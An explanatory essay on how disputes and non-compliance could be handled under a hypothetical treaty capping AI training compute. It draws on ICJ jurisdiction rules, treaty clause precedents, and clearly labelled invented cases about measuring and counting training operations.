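# Dispute settlement and non-compliance procedures in a potential AI treaty

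## What states would disagree about under an AI treaty

In international law, dispute settlement means the procedures states use to resolve disagreements about their obligations without using force. These range from private talks between two foreign ministries to a judgment by the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations. Many treaties also have a non-compliance procedure, in which a body set up under the treaty examines a party's non-compliance and tries to bring it back into compliance without a lawsuit. Non-compliance here means any failure to meet a treaty obligation, whether from intent, incapacity or misunderstanding.

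A treaty that limited how powerful an AI system anyone may build would need procedures for settling disputes and handling non-compliance, because its parties would eventually disagree about what the limit means or whether someone has exceeded it. No such treaty exists, so anyone choosing among these procedures has to judge them by their record under other treaties and by how they would handle hypothetical cases.

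### What counts as a dispute

The standard definition of a dispute comes from the 1924 Mavrommatis case, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), described it as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact", or a conflict of legal views or interests, between two parties. Taken alone, that definition covers almost any difference of opinion, but the ICJ later narrowed it. In 1962 it required that one party's claim be "positively opposed" by the other, and in 2016 it added that the respondent must have known, or could not have failed to know, of that opposition.

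The 2016 case began as a complaint about arms control. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had repeatedly tested nuclear weapons, sued the United Kingdom for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The Marshall Islands relied heavily on two of its own public statements. In September 2013, its foreign minister had urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, it had declared that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations.

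Two statements by the Marshall Islands were not enough to establish a legal dispute with Britain, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Arms and Disarmament (Judgment)* (2016). The 2013 statement urged disarmament but accused nobody of a breach. The Nayarit statement alleged a breach but did not specify anything Britain had done, and Britain had not attended the conference. The lawsuit itself could not create the dispute either, because a respondent must have a chance to react before proceedings begin. The judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote ended the case.

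Judge James Crawford wrote in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 2016) that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever before rejected a case outright because no dispute existed on the day of filing, and that he could not find the awareness test in the earlier case law. The majority disagreed and cited two earlier judgments. Because the bench was so evenly divided, a state planning to complain under an AI treaty would be safer satisfying the stricter reading by naming the other party, saying what it did, and waiting for an answer.

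The International Court of Justice has held that a dispute can exist even if the accused state never answers, because the Court may infer opposition from silence where a claim calls for a response. Where jurisdiction rests on general declarations accepting the Court's authority, the complaining state normally does not have to protest formally or negotiate before bringing a case.

States in a dispute disagree about meaning when they read the treaty's words differently, for example on whether "training" includes preparing data. They disagree about fact when they read the treaty the same way but give different accounts of what happened. Compliance depends on both what the treaty requires and what the party did, so two states that disagree about compliance usually disagree about meaning or fact. They should find out which before they pick a procedure, because measuring how hard a computer chip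 worked takes engineers rather than lawyers, and engineers have no authority to decide what a treaty means.

Some treaties treat disputes about interpretation differently from disputes about compliance. *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a thesis on the 1972 ban on biological weapons, contrasts two of the convention's articles. Under Article V, the parties consult one another about problems of interpretation as well as compliance. Article VI allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, but only about a breach, so a state cannot use it if it only disagrees with another party about what the convention means.

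### Claims against a state and reviews of its performance

Dispute settlement requires one state to accuse another, accept the harm to diplomatic relations, and face opposition. A non-compliance procedure can work without any of this. A committee or council reviews a party's performance. Depending on the treaty, another party, the treaty's secretariat, or the party that has fallen short may start the process. Many of these procedures are facilitative, meaning they aim to help the party comply, through advice, money or a timetable, rather than penalise it.

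Fact-finding can serve either purpose. According to the same thesis, it does not require a dispute under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors routinely check parties' declarations, whether or not anyone has complained. A challenge inspection does start with a suspicion, because another party requests a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

The distinction between disputes and non-compliance matters because much non-compliance involves no disagreement. If a government misses a deadline and admits it, there are no opposing claims, so under the 2016 test a court would have nothing to decide. A treaty with a court clause and no other procedure would have no way to deal with that failure.

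### The menu in Article 33

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter applies to disputes that are likely, if they continue, to endanger international peace and security. The parties must first seek a solution by "negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement", through regional bodies, or by other peaceful means of their own choice. States must settle their disputes peacefully, but Lapidoth points out in *Some Reflections on Peaceful Means for the Settlement of Inter-State Disputes* that they have no duty to use any particular mechanism unless they have agreed to one.

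The table orders the methods of settling disputes by how much control the parties give up. It also lists good offices, which Article 33 omits but lawyers usually include.

| Means | What an outsider does | Effect of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing; only the parties take part | Binds only if the parties conclude a binding agreement |
| Good offices | Brings the parties together | As for negotiation |
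| Mediation | Joins the talks and suggests terms | Advisory |
| Inquiry | Establishes disputed facts | Advisory, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Conciliation | Studies the whole dispute and recommends a settlement | Advisory |
| Arbitration | Decides, through judges chosen for the one case | Binding |
| Judicial settlement | Decides, through a standing court with its own rules | Binding |

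Negotiation leaves the parties in full control of the dispute. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) credits it with solving most disputes but gives no count. Parties also usually try it before using any method further down the table.

Inquiry is the method designed for disputes about fact. The Hague Convention of 1907 recommended commissions of inquiry for such disputes. According to the United Nations handbook, the commissioners hear the parties, question witnesses and experts, and visit sites with the parties' consent. Under the 1907 rules, they sat in private and published their papers only if the parties agreed, which would suit a government worried about its technical secrets. But the convention recommended inquiry only for disputes involving "neither honour nor essential interests", and a government may well regard its largest AI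 data centre as an essential interest. States have sometimes used inquiry in grave matters anyway, as Britain and Russia did in the Dogger Bank case after Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in 1904.

The main division in the table is between conciliation and arbitration. According to a University of London study guide, the parties remain free to accept or reject any proposal under the procedures above that line, while a third party's decision binds them under those below it. The two procedures below the line differ less from each other, although a court works under stricter procedural rules than an arbitral tribunal, according to the International Court of Justice's *Handbook* (2019). Regional bodies have no fixed place on the scale because their powers depend on their founding treaties. The phrase "other peaceful means" allows several procedures that are very important in arms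 control and environmental law. They include the consultative commission, which is a standing and confidential body of the parties' own delegates, and expert determination, in which specialists make a finding on a technical question.

A party has a legal duty to carry out a binding result. It may lawfully decline to follow an advisory one, though this may have political consequences. We cannot tell from a result's legal status alone whether a party will comply. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that states have an obligation to pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution every year, but in 2014 the Marshall Islands was still seeking a judgment against a nuclear power for failing to meet that obligation.

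If the parties can't settle a dispute by the methods listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation or arbitration, Article 37 directs them to take it to the Security Council. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, both have a veto there.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

Few of the promises states have made each other about AI are legally binding. The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which governments began signing in 2024. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but its dispute clause requires only negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice. The European Union's AI Act also binds EU members, but it is EU legislation backed by EU courts. The declarations that governments have signed at AI summits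 since 2023 are not legally binding. No treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although researchers have drafted several that would.

The most prominent current proposal is British. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement of 30 November, announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four guardrails:

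- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The statement leaves open whether the compact would be legally binding, and it contains neither a cap on training nor a procedure for settling disagreements. If governments turned those guardrails into obligations, they would first argue about definitions, such as how fast "quick" is and what counts as an incident. More detail may come soon, since Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

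Britain has given the idea some support. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was already presenting the country as an honest broker in September. The government has since put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) makes plain that the plan depends on Washington and Beijing. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Brookings' July briefing paper, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), found that the two countries are moving further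 apart. A political compact in 2027 looks possible, but a binding cap with inspectors is much further off.

### Four invented disputes

Suppose, however, that states did agree on one. The treaty, the states and the facts in the four cases below are all invented.

The treaty caps any single training run at 10^26 operations. In a training run, chips adjust a model's internal numbers by processing huge amounts of data. The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes is the model's training compute. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

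Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a system is safe. They use compute thresholds instead because they judge that AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that approach.

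The treaty also obliges each party to declare an inventory of its AI chips. Inspectors can use the inventory for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

**The measurement dispute.** State A trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed throughout, the run would come to

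30,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 = 2.59 × 10^26 operations.

No real run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation. State B puts utilisation at 40%, which gives 1.04 × 10^26 operations and a breach, while State A puts it at 30%, which gives 7.8 × 10^25 and no breach. The two governments agree on the number of chips, the length of the run and the meaning of the cap, and disagree only about utilisation. The run breaches the cap if utilisation is above 38.6%, so State B's accusation is wrong if its estimate is even 1.5 percentage points too high.

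**The counting dispute.** Suppose both states accept the 40% figure for the same run, but two fifths of the operations went into generating synthetic data, which is text an existing model wrote for the new model to learn from. State A argues that generating training data is not training, so those operations should not count. Without them, the total is 6.2 × 10^25, well under the cap. State B replies that they were part of making the model, so the total is 1.04 × 10^26.

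The disagreement is about what "training run" means, so better instruments would not settle it. A drafter could easily fail to foresee it. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of building a model, and remark that future agreements may need to cover later training or inference, the running of a finished model. Generating synthetic data is inference done to support training, so it is unclear whether it counts as part of the training run. Because the run is less than 4% over the cap, excluding just a tenth of the synthetic data would bring State A under it.

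**The late declaration.** State C misses the deadline for its chip inventory because the responsible office lacks the staff to compile it, and it admits this. Everyone agrees on what the treaty requires and on what happened, so this is non-compliance through incapacity, not a dispute in the Mavrommatis sense. Until the inventory arrives, inspectors have no baseline against which to account for State C's chips. A government with something to hide might also plead a shortage of staff, and other states would struggle for a while to tell the two cases apart.

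**A hidden data centre.** State A conceals a data centre and leaves it out of its inventory. State B knows of it only through national technical means, a state's own intelligence sources, such as satellites. State B has said nothing, so no legal dispute exists yet under the Court's 2016 test. To create one, State B must make a claim clear enough for State A to recognise, but the more details it gives, the more it reveals about what its satellites or agents can see. State A will presumably deny the claim, and State B will then have to prove it with evidence it may be unwilling to disclose.

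Even a small hall could matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places could carry out a large training run together. Six such groups would equal the 30,000 chips in the measurement dispute. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for covert data centres, which may be hard to detect. Tracking might stop State A from filling the hall, but it does not help State B decide what to do with a satellite photograph.

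## Consent and the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. Every member of the United Nations is automatically a party to the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, but this does not count as consent to any particular case. Signing an AI treaty would therefore not give the Court authority over disputes about it unless the states involved also consented in one of the ways the Statute allows.

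### Four ways to consent

Two states already in a dispute can sign a special agreement to take it to the Court. They write the question together, which limits what the judges can decide. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) gives the example of the United States and Canada, which took a maritime boundary dispute to the Court this way in 1981. The two countries also arranged for five judges, rather than the full Court, to hear the case with help from a technical expert.

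States can also consent before a dispute arises by including a compromissory clause in a treaty, which sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. A state can also accept the Court's authority over legal disputes in general by making a declaration under the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute. Either form of advance consent can give the Court compulsory jurisdiction, the power to hear a case on one state's application.

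The remaining possibility is consent after filing, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. A state files a case against another that has never consented and invites it to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court takes no action in the case until that state consents. France accepted such an invitation from Djibouti in 2006, but none of the six nuclear powers that the Marshall Islands invited in 2014 accepted.

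*Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny 2026), an article on Canada's relations with the Court, reports that only about one case in three has rested on an optional-clause declaration. Treaty clauses are in practice the most important source of compulsory jurisdiction, so whether disputes under an AI treaty reach the Court would depend more on how the treaty is drafted than on optional-clause declarations.

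### Declarations under the optional clause

Article 36(2) covers legal disputes about the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, any fact that would amount to a breach, and the reparation owed for a breach. Both the counting dispute and the measurement dispute would fall into these categories.

Iceland accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction by declaration on 26 February 2026, bringing the number of states with such declarations to 75 (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The number was still 75 in late May (Centre for International Law, 2026, *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin*). That is 39% of the 193 UN members, but the system applies to a dispute only if both sides have made a declaration. The 75 states form 2,775 of the 18,528 possible pairs of UN members, so the system covers at most 15% of pairs.

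The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States accepted that jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985. France has also ended its acceptance, and China and Russia do not appear in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. An AI dispute between the United States and China could not reach the Court through such declarations.

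Many declarations also contain reservations, which exclude certain kinds of dispute. Penny counted at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations in force before Iceland's. Poland's 2024 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, excludes disputes about borders, environmental protection and foreign debts, among others. Germany has excluded certain military matters since 2008, in wording that Völkerrechtsblog's *Yet to be deployed* calls "immensely broad". A government worried about its AI programme could likewise exclude disputes about advanced computing.

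The Court can hear only disputes that both states' declarations cover, so each state can rely on the other's reservations. Suppose State A excludes national security disputes and State B excludes nothing. State B cannot sue State A over national security, and if State A sues State B over it, State B can use State A's reservation to block the case.

A well-timed reservation can prevent the Court from ruling on a dispute. In May 1994, Canada excluded disputes about its fisheries enforcement in part of the Northwest Atlantic from the Court's jurisdiction, two days before controversial changes to its fisheries law took effect. In March 1995, Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, but the Court found that the reservation left it without jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether Canada had acted lawfully. The judges accepted that states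 sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position".

A state can also time its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to suit a particular case. Iran made a declaration covering only disputes about state immunity on 26 June 2023 and sued Canada the next day. Two months later Canada tightened its own terms. A state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction for less than a year can no longer sue Canada, and every claimant must give six months' written notice. Canada also kept its right to change or withdraw its declaration with immediate effect, so it has six months after receiving notice to remove the Court's jurisdiction over the dispute. Britain's declaration has combined six months' notice with a right of immediate withdrawal since 2017.

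British and Canadian officials defend the notice period as time for negotiation. Penny replies that a state has less reason to compromise if it can prevent the lawsuit. He concedes that withdrawing to avoid a particular case would carry a political cost, but concludes that Canada's acceptance is now compulsory in name only. Poland also requires six months' notice, but its own withdrawal takes six months to take effect, so a claimant could still bring its case if it filed as soon as its notice expired.

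According to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026), Germany narrowed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in October 2025, in response to a case that Nicaragua had filed against it over Gaza. A change like this normally affects only future cases. Still, a government that becomes less willing to accept the Court's jurisdiction can revise its declaration alone, but needs the other parties' agreement to rewrite a treaty clause.

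### How one word in a treaty clause decides who can sue

Under Article 22 of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, a dispute that is not settled by negotiation or the convention's own procedures goes to the Court "at the request of any of the parties to the dispute", so either state can start a case alone. The claimant must first genuinely try to settle, however. The Court dismissed Georgia's case against Russia in 2011 because Georgia had not tried to negotiate about racial discrimination. Ukraine did try, and in 2019 the Court allowed its claim under the same article to proceed.

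If "any" became "all", the respondent would have to join the request and could prevent a case by declining. A state can achieve much the same effect for itself by entering a reservation when it joins. The United States did so by requiring its specific consent to each case under Article 22, and China rejected the article altogether. The Soviet Union had a similar reservation but withdrew it in 1989, so Georgia and Ukraine could later sue Russia.

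In 2006 the Court dismissed a case by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Rwanda, partly because Rwanda then had reservations to the clauses giving the Court jurisdiction under the genocide and racial discrimination conventions. Rwanda has since withdrawn those reservations, and Raman, Win and Unnikrishnan (2026) report that Congo filed a new case against it in 2026 under those two conventions and two others.

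Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much weaker. The parties to a dispute must consult and look for a settlement, which may include going to the Court "by mutual consent", according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*. This adds nothing to the Court's jurisdiction, because two willing states can always sign a special agreement to go there. The convention's Executive Council may offer its good offices, call on the parties to start a procedure of their choice, and recommend a time limit, but it cannot send them to the Court under this article.

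Some security-related treaties fall between these two. Under the 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material, either party to an unsettled dispute can request arbitration or a referral to the Court. The 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires arbitration first, and a party can go to the Court if the two sides cannot organise the arbitration within six months. Both conventions let a state opt out of these provisions when it joins. China opted out of these provisions in the nuclear material convention, and the United States did so in the nuclear terrorism convention.

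Negotiators can also put the clause giving the Court jurisdiction in a separate optional protocol, as they did for the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2005 the United States left that protocol but remained a party to the convention.

| Type of clause | Example | Who can start a case | Position of a state that joins the treaty and does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any party may refer | Racial discrimination convention | Either state alone | Has consented |
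| Any party may refer, with an opt-out | Nuclear material and nuclear terrorism conventions | Either state alone, unless one has opted out | Has consented |
| Optional protocol | Consular relations convention | Either state alone, if both have joined the protocol | Has not consented |
| Mutual consent | Chemical Weapons Convention | Only both states together | Has not consented |

The choice between an opt-out clause and an optional protocol could matter a good deal for an AI treaty. A government that wants to avoid the Court has to declare this openly when it joins a treaty with an opt-out clause, but doesn't have to do anything under an optional protocol.

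### Advisory opinions

The Court can also answer legal questions outside a lawsuit by giving an advisory opinion, but states cannot request one. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about matters within their own field of work. Advisory opinions are not binding, although governments generally treat them as authoritative.

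In May 2026 the Court used this procedure to settle a question much like the counting dispute. Two and a half years earlier, in November 2023, the International Labour Organization had asked whether a 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, which the convention does not mention. The Court applied the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and found that it does, according to the Centre for International Law.

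Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council and the Conference of all the parties can each request an advisory opinion from the Court, but only if the General Assembly authorises it. A similar provision in an AI treaty would allow the Court to interpret the treaty even if the state most affected objected. This procedure would suit the counting dispute but not the measurement dispute, which raises no legal question.

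### Interim orders, delay and technical evidence

A judgment takes years, so a claimant can ask for provisional measures, which are orders that protect the rights at stake until the Court decides the case. The Court confirmed in 2001 that these orders are binding. Before issuing one, the judges must find that they probably have jurisdiction, that the claimed rights are plausible, and that there is a real and urgent risk of irreparable harm. The Court can act quickly, as it did when South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention on 29 December 2023 and obtained an order four weeks later. But it refused Nicaragua's request for measures against Germany in April 2024.

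The rest of a case moves far more slowly. The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide in November 2019, and EJIL: Talk!'s *International Court of Justice* dates the Court's judgment to 19 November 2026. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024, and the news agency report *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) shows that Germany was still contesting jurisdiction at a hearing in September 2026. Australia's case against Japan over Antarctic whaling took just under four years. The training run in the counting dispute lasted 100 days, so only an interim order could arrive during a run of that length.

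The Court usually hears technical evidence from the parties' own experts, whom the other side can question, as happened in the whaling case. The judges can also appoint experts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, they sent naval officers to find out whether Albania could have seen someone laying the mines that damaged two British warships. The officers concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed, and the Court relied on their report in holding Albania responsible.

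The Court has not always appointed experts to help it assess scientific evidence. In a 2010 case about pollution from a pulp mill on the Uruguay River, Argentina and Uruguay submitted large amounts of conflicting scientific data, and the Court assessed it alone. Two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, objected that the Court was not equipped to do so. The Court has since appointed experts in other cases, including two who studied a disputed stretch of coast between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

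In the measurement dispute, a court-appointed engineer could estimate utilisation well enough if State A handed over its data-centre logs. The Court can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, but it cannot seize them. A government would also be reluctant to provide them because the Court publishes pleadings and generally holds its hearings in public.

### If a state ignores the judgment

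Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state must comply with a judgment in any case to which it is a party. If it does not, the other party can appeal to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment. A permanent member can veto those measures, as the United States did in 1986 after losing to Nicaragua. Compliance with a ruling against one of the main AI powers would therefore depend on political pressure and on that government's concern for its reputation.

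### The counting dispute under a mandatory clause

Suppose the AI treaty copies the wording of Article 22. State B first writes to State A, names the training run, and explains why the operations used for synthetic data put the run over the cap. State A rejects the claim. State B then negotiates seriously and keeps a record, to avoid Georgia's mistake.

If the talks fail, State B files an application, which does not require State A's agreement. It can ask for provisional measures at the same time, such as an order that State A preserve its training records. An order halting State A's next run would be harder to obtain, since State B would have to show an urgent risk of irreparable harm, and a run 4% over a cap may not appear to pose one.

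State A can then object to the Court's jurisdiction, which suspends the rest of the case until the judges rule on the objection. It might argue that its AI programme is a matter of national security, but that argument should fail unless the treaty or a reservation excludes such matters. Other parties to the treaty can intervene to give their views on its meaning. This is realistic, because in March 2026 alone seven states, including the United States, filed to intervene in South Africa's case against Israel. The Court's interpretation would then bind any states that intervened as well as the two litigants.

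On the merits, the judges would start with the ordinary meaning of "training run", read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. State A has a good argument from the wording, because generating text does not adjust the new model's internal numbers. The treaty's purpose gives State B a good argument too, because if synthetic data never counted, a party could use unlimited compute to generate it and still report a run below the cap. The negotiating record and the way other parties had counted their own runs might also help.

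The judges could also take a middle course and count only the synthetic text used to train the new model. Developers often generate more text than they use. If State A had discarded even a tenth of its synthetic data, it would be under the cap and win.

The judgment would probably come four to seven years after the run. Rivals would have overtaken the model long before then, so the judgment would do little about it, but it would give the parties a common way of counting. The Court would need almost no secret evidence, since the two states already agree on the facts. The counting dispute is therefore about as suitable for the Court as an AI dispute could be.

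### The counting dispute under a mutual-consent clause

If the treaty copied Article XIV, State B could send the same letter, consult with State A, and propose going to the Court. If State A declined, State B could not use the clause to bring the case alone.

State B can still file and invite State A to consent, although State A has just refused. If both states have made optional-clause declarations, State B can try to rely on those, but the result may depend on small differences in wording. Australia's declaration excludes any dispute that the parties have agreed to settle by "some other method of peaceful settlement", and a respondent with that reservation could argue that the treaty's consultation clause is such a method. Austria's declaration excludes a dispute only if the other method leads to a "final and binding decision", which consultation does not.

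The most promising option is an advisory opinion. State B would need enough support among the treaty's parties to request one, and then authorisation from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. State A could be outvoted at both stages, but it could lawfully disregard the opinion.

If none of this works, each state keeps its own interpretation. This favours State A, which reads the cap as applying only to the three fifths of its compute that it calls training. At the same proportions, it could use 1.67 × 10^26 operations on its next model and still claim to comply. State B could protest or start counting the same way. If it did the latter, the effective limit would rise by two thirds without anyone amending the treaty.

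State A might still agree to go to the Court. It may fear that State B will find a loophole of its own, or want certainty before spending billions on a larger training run. A special agreement would let the two governments ask the Court only whether generating synthetic data counts as training, and keep everything else about State A's data centres out of the case.

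## Why states refuse compulsory adjudication of security matters

Governments often accept the International Court of Justice's authority under human rights treaties, such as the racial discrimination convention, but withhold it under arms control treaties, such as the chemical weapons convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause for referring disputes to the court at all. Several of the usual explanations are incomplete because they account for governments' general dislike of being sued but not for this difference between human rights and arms control.

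### Keeping control of the dispute

A government that negotiates with a rival can trade one issue for another, delay, avoid public embarrassment or drop the matter. It gives up most of that freedom once the rival can take it to court, and the judgment may become a precedent. On this view, governments keep security disputes out of court because they expect to do better by bargaining.

Guzman (2002) argues in *The Cost of Credibility*, an economic analysis of why states avoid clauses that send treaty disputes to court, that governments under such a clause can still negotiate until one of them gives up on the talks. For example, between 35% and 40% of cases filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO) settled before a panel took them up. He adds that a government signing a treaty cannot tell whether it will later be the accuser or the accused. The clause takes away its control over cases brought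 by others but also lets it take its own opponents to court.

This reply is weaker where states differ in power. Guzman accepts that a dispute settlement clause makes any settlement less favorable to the party in breach, and a strong state that usually wins by bargaining has more to lose from this. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, quotes the political scientist Randall Stone's conclusion that informal arrangements mainly serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect the weak. States also often know whether they would be the accuser or the accused. The Marshall Islands, for example, has no nuclear weapons, so it could accuse the nuclear powers of failing to disarm with little fear of a countersuit.

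### Fear of losing, and vital interests

Guzman doubts that governments refuse compulsory adjudication simply because they mind losing a case more than they enjoy winning one. A state has many agreements with many partners, so it can absorb a loss under one of them, much as an investor with a diversified portfolio can absorb one company's bad year. An adjudication clause may also make a treaty less risky by making the other side less likely to cheat. And nobody can force a state to obey a judgment, so the most it can lose is its reputation and whatever sanctions follow.

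A state that ignores a judgment cannot undo the losses it suffered during the proceedings. If a government reveals the layout of a data centre in its defence, for example, refusing to comply with the judgment will not make the layout secret again.

Governments have often stated the same fear as a principle. When Britain and France agreed in 1903 to send legal disputes to arbitration, they excluded any that affected their vital interests, independence or honour. The American lawyer Louis Henkin, whom Guzman quotes, wrote that nations will not adjudicate what they feel they "could not afford to lose". Guzman again answers that such a state would ignore the judgment, so fear of losing cannot by itself explain why it avoids a compulsory adjudication clause.

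The International Court of Justice has never accepted that a dispute is unsuitable for judges because it affects a state's vital interests. In 1984, the United States argued that an ongoing armed conflict was a matter for the Security Council, but all sixteen judges, including the American judge, found Nicaragua's claim admissible.

Some states have also chosen to adjudicate vital interests. Chad and Libya fought for years over the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert along their border, before they agreed to take the dispute to the Court. The judges awarded the strip to Chad in February 1994, and Libyan troops had left by the end of May. But the two governments consented after the fighting, when they knew exactly what they were putting at risk, whereas states that accept a compulsory clause consent to the adjudication of disputes that have not yet arisen.

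### Secret evidence

In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it over American support for the contra rebels. It said that much of its evidence against Nicaragua came from highly sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or to a bench with two judges from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

The need to protect classified evidence distinguishes security from most other subjects. A fisheries dispute, for example, rarely depends on evidence from a satellite whose capabilities are secret. Withholding evidence also harms an accuser more than a defendant. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders that the Court had requested, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. But an accuser that withholds its best evidence may fail to prove its claim.

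Even the evidence a government does release may not be enough to prove its case. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. It later told the Court that other mines found nearby carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that the United States had not proved Iran was responsible for the mine.

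Secrecy explains less of states' reluctance than it did in 1985, because commercial satellites, phone videos and United Nations investigators now supply evidence that anyone can use. Secrecy is also irrelevant to disputes about what a treaty means, so a government that cared only about protecting its sources could let the Court interpret the treaty but not rule on facts.

### Delay and distrust of judges

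Iran's case over the oil platforms took eleven years. Such delay is a good reason to doubt that a court can stop an arms race, but it doesn't explain well why states reject court clauses. The Court is also slow in fisheries cases, and a government that expects to be the defendant may welcome the delay. A fast ruling doesn't guarantee compliance either. Australia sued France in May 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. About six weeks later, the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France continued testing that summer.

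The United States accused Warsaw Pact judges of bias. In 2005, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo tested for bias in a statistical study of the Court's votes. They found strong evidence that judges favour their own states and states of similar wealth, but little or no evidence that military alliances influence them. A government might also distrust the Court because judges may read into a treaty obligations that its negotiators never agreed to. Guzman counts such a ruling as a mistake, and suggests that the risk of one explains why states avoid court clauses in open-ended agreements.

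### Guzman's model

Guzman's own explanation, in *The Design of International Agreements* (2003), starts from the penalties for breaching international law. When a company breaks a contract, a court usually orders it to compensate the other side, so one party gains what the other loses. When a state loses a case, the main penalty is damage to its reputation. Other governments trust its promises less, but the victim gains little or nothing from that. States could agree to pay each other damages, but Guzman observes that they almost never do.

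A court clause therefore increases the two parties' combined loss from each breach. They should want one only if the prospect of a ruling prevents enough breaches to make up for that extra loss. Guzman assumes that each state acts as a single, rational decision-maker and signs before it knows how much it could later gain by cheating. He also assumes that a ruling hurts the violator's reputation in a way that the victim's accusation cannot, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell who is at fault.

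Suppose two states expect a 30% chance of a breach without a clause and 20% with one, and that a ruling costs the violator 10 units of reputation. Let *H* be the joint harm of a breach, meaning everything the two states lose between them minus whatever the violator gains. The expected cost is

without a clause: 0.30 × *H*

with a clause: 0.20 × (*H* + 10) = 0.20*H* + 2

The clause saves 0.10*H* and costs 2, so it pays if *H* is above 20. If it cut the chance of a breach only to 29%, it would save 0.01*H* and cost 2.9, and *H* would have to exceed 290. (Guzman also allows for a small gain in reputation from accepting a clause at all, which would lower both figures.)

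He therefore predicts that court clauses are rarer when the stakes are high. The prospect of losing 10 would stop a state from breaking a fisheries treaty to gain 8, but it would make almost no difference to a state that could gain 500 by breaking an arms treaty. In the arms treaty, the clause would prevent few breaches and add a loss to each one that still occurred.

Guzman's argument has a gap, because the joint harm from a breach may grow with the stakes. In the example, a joint harm of 1,000 would justify the clause even if the clause cut the chance of a breach only to 29%. His prediction holds only if the deterrent effect shrinks faster than the harm grows, which is plausible but which he does not prove. It is most convincing for contests between rivals in which one side gains about as much as the other loses, because the joint harm is then small.

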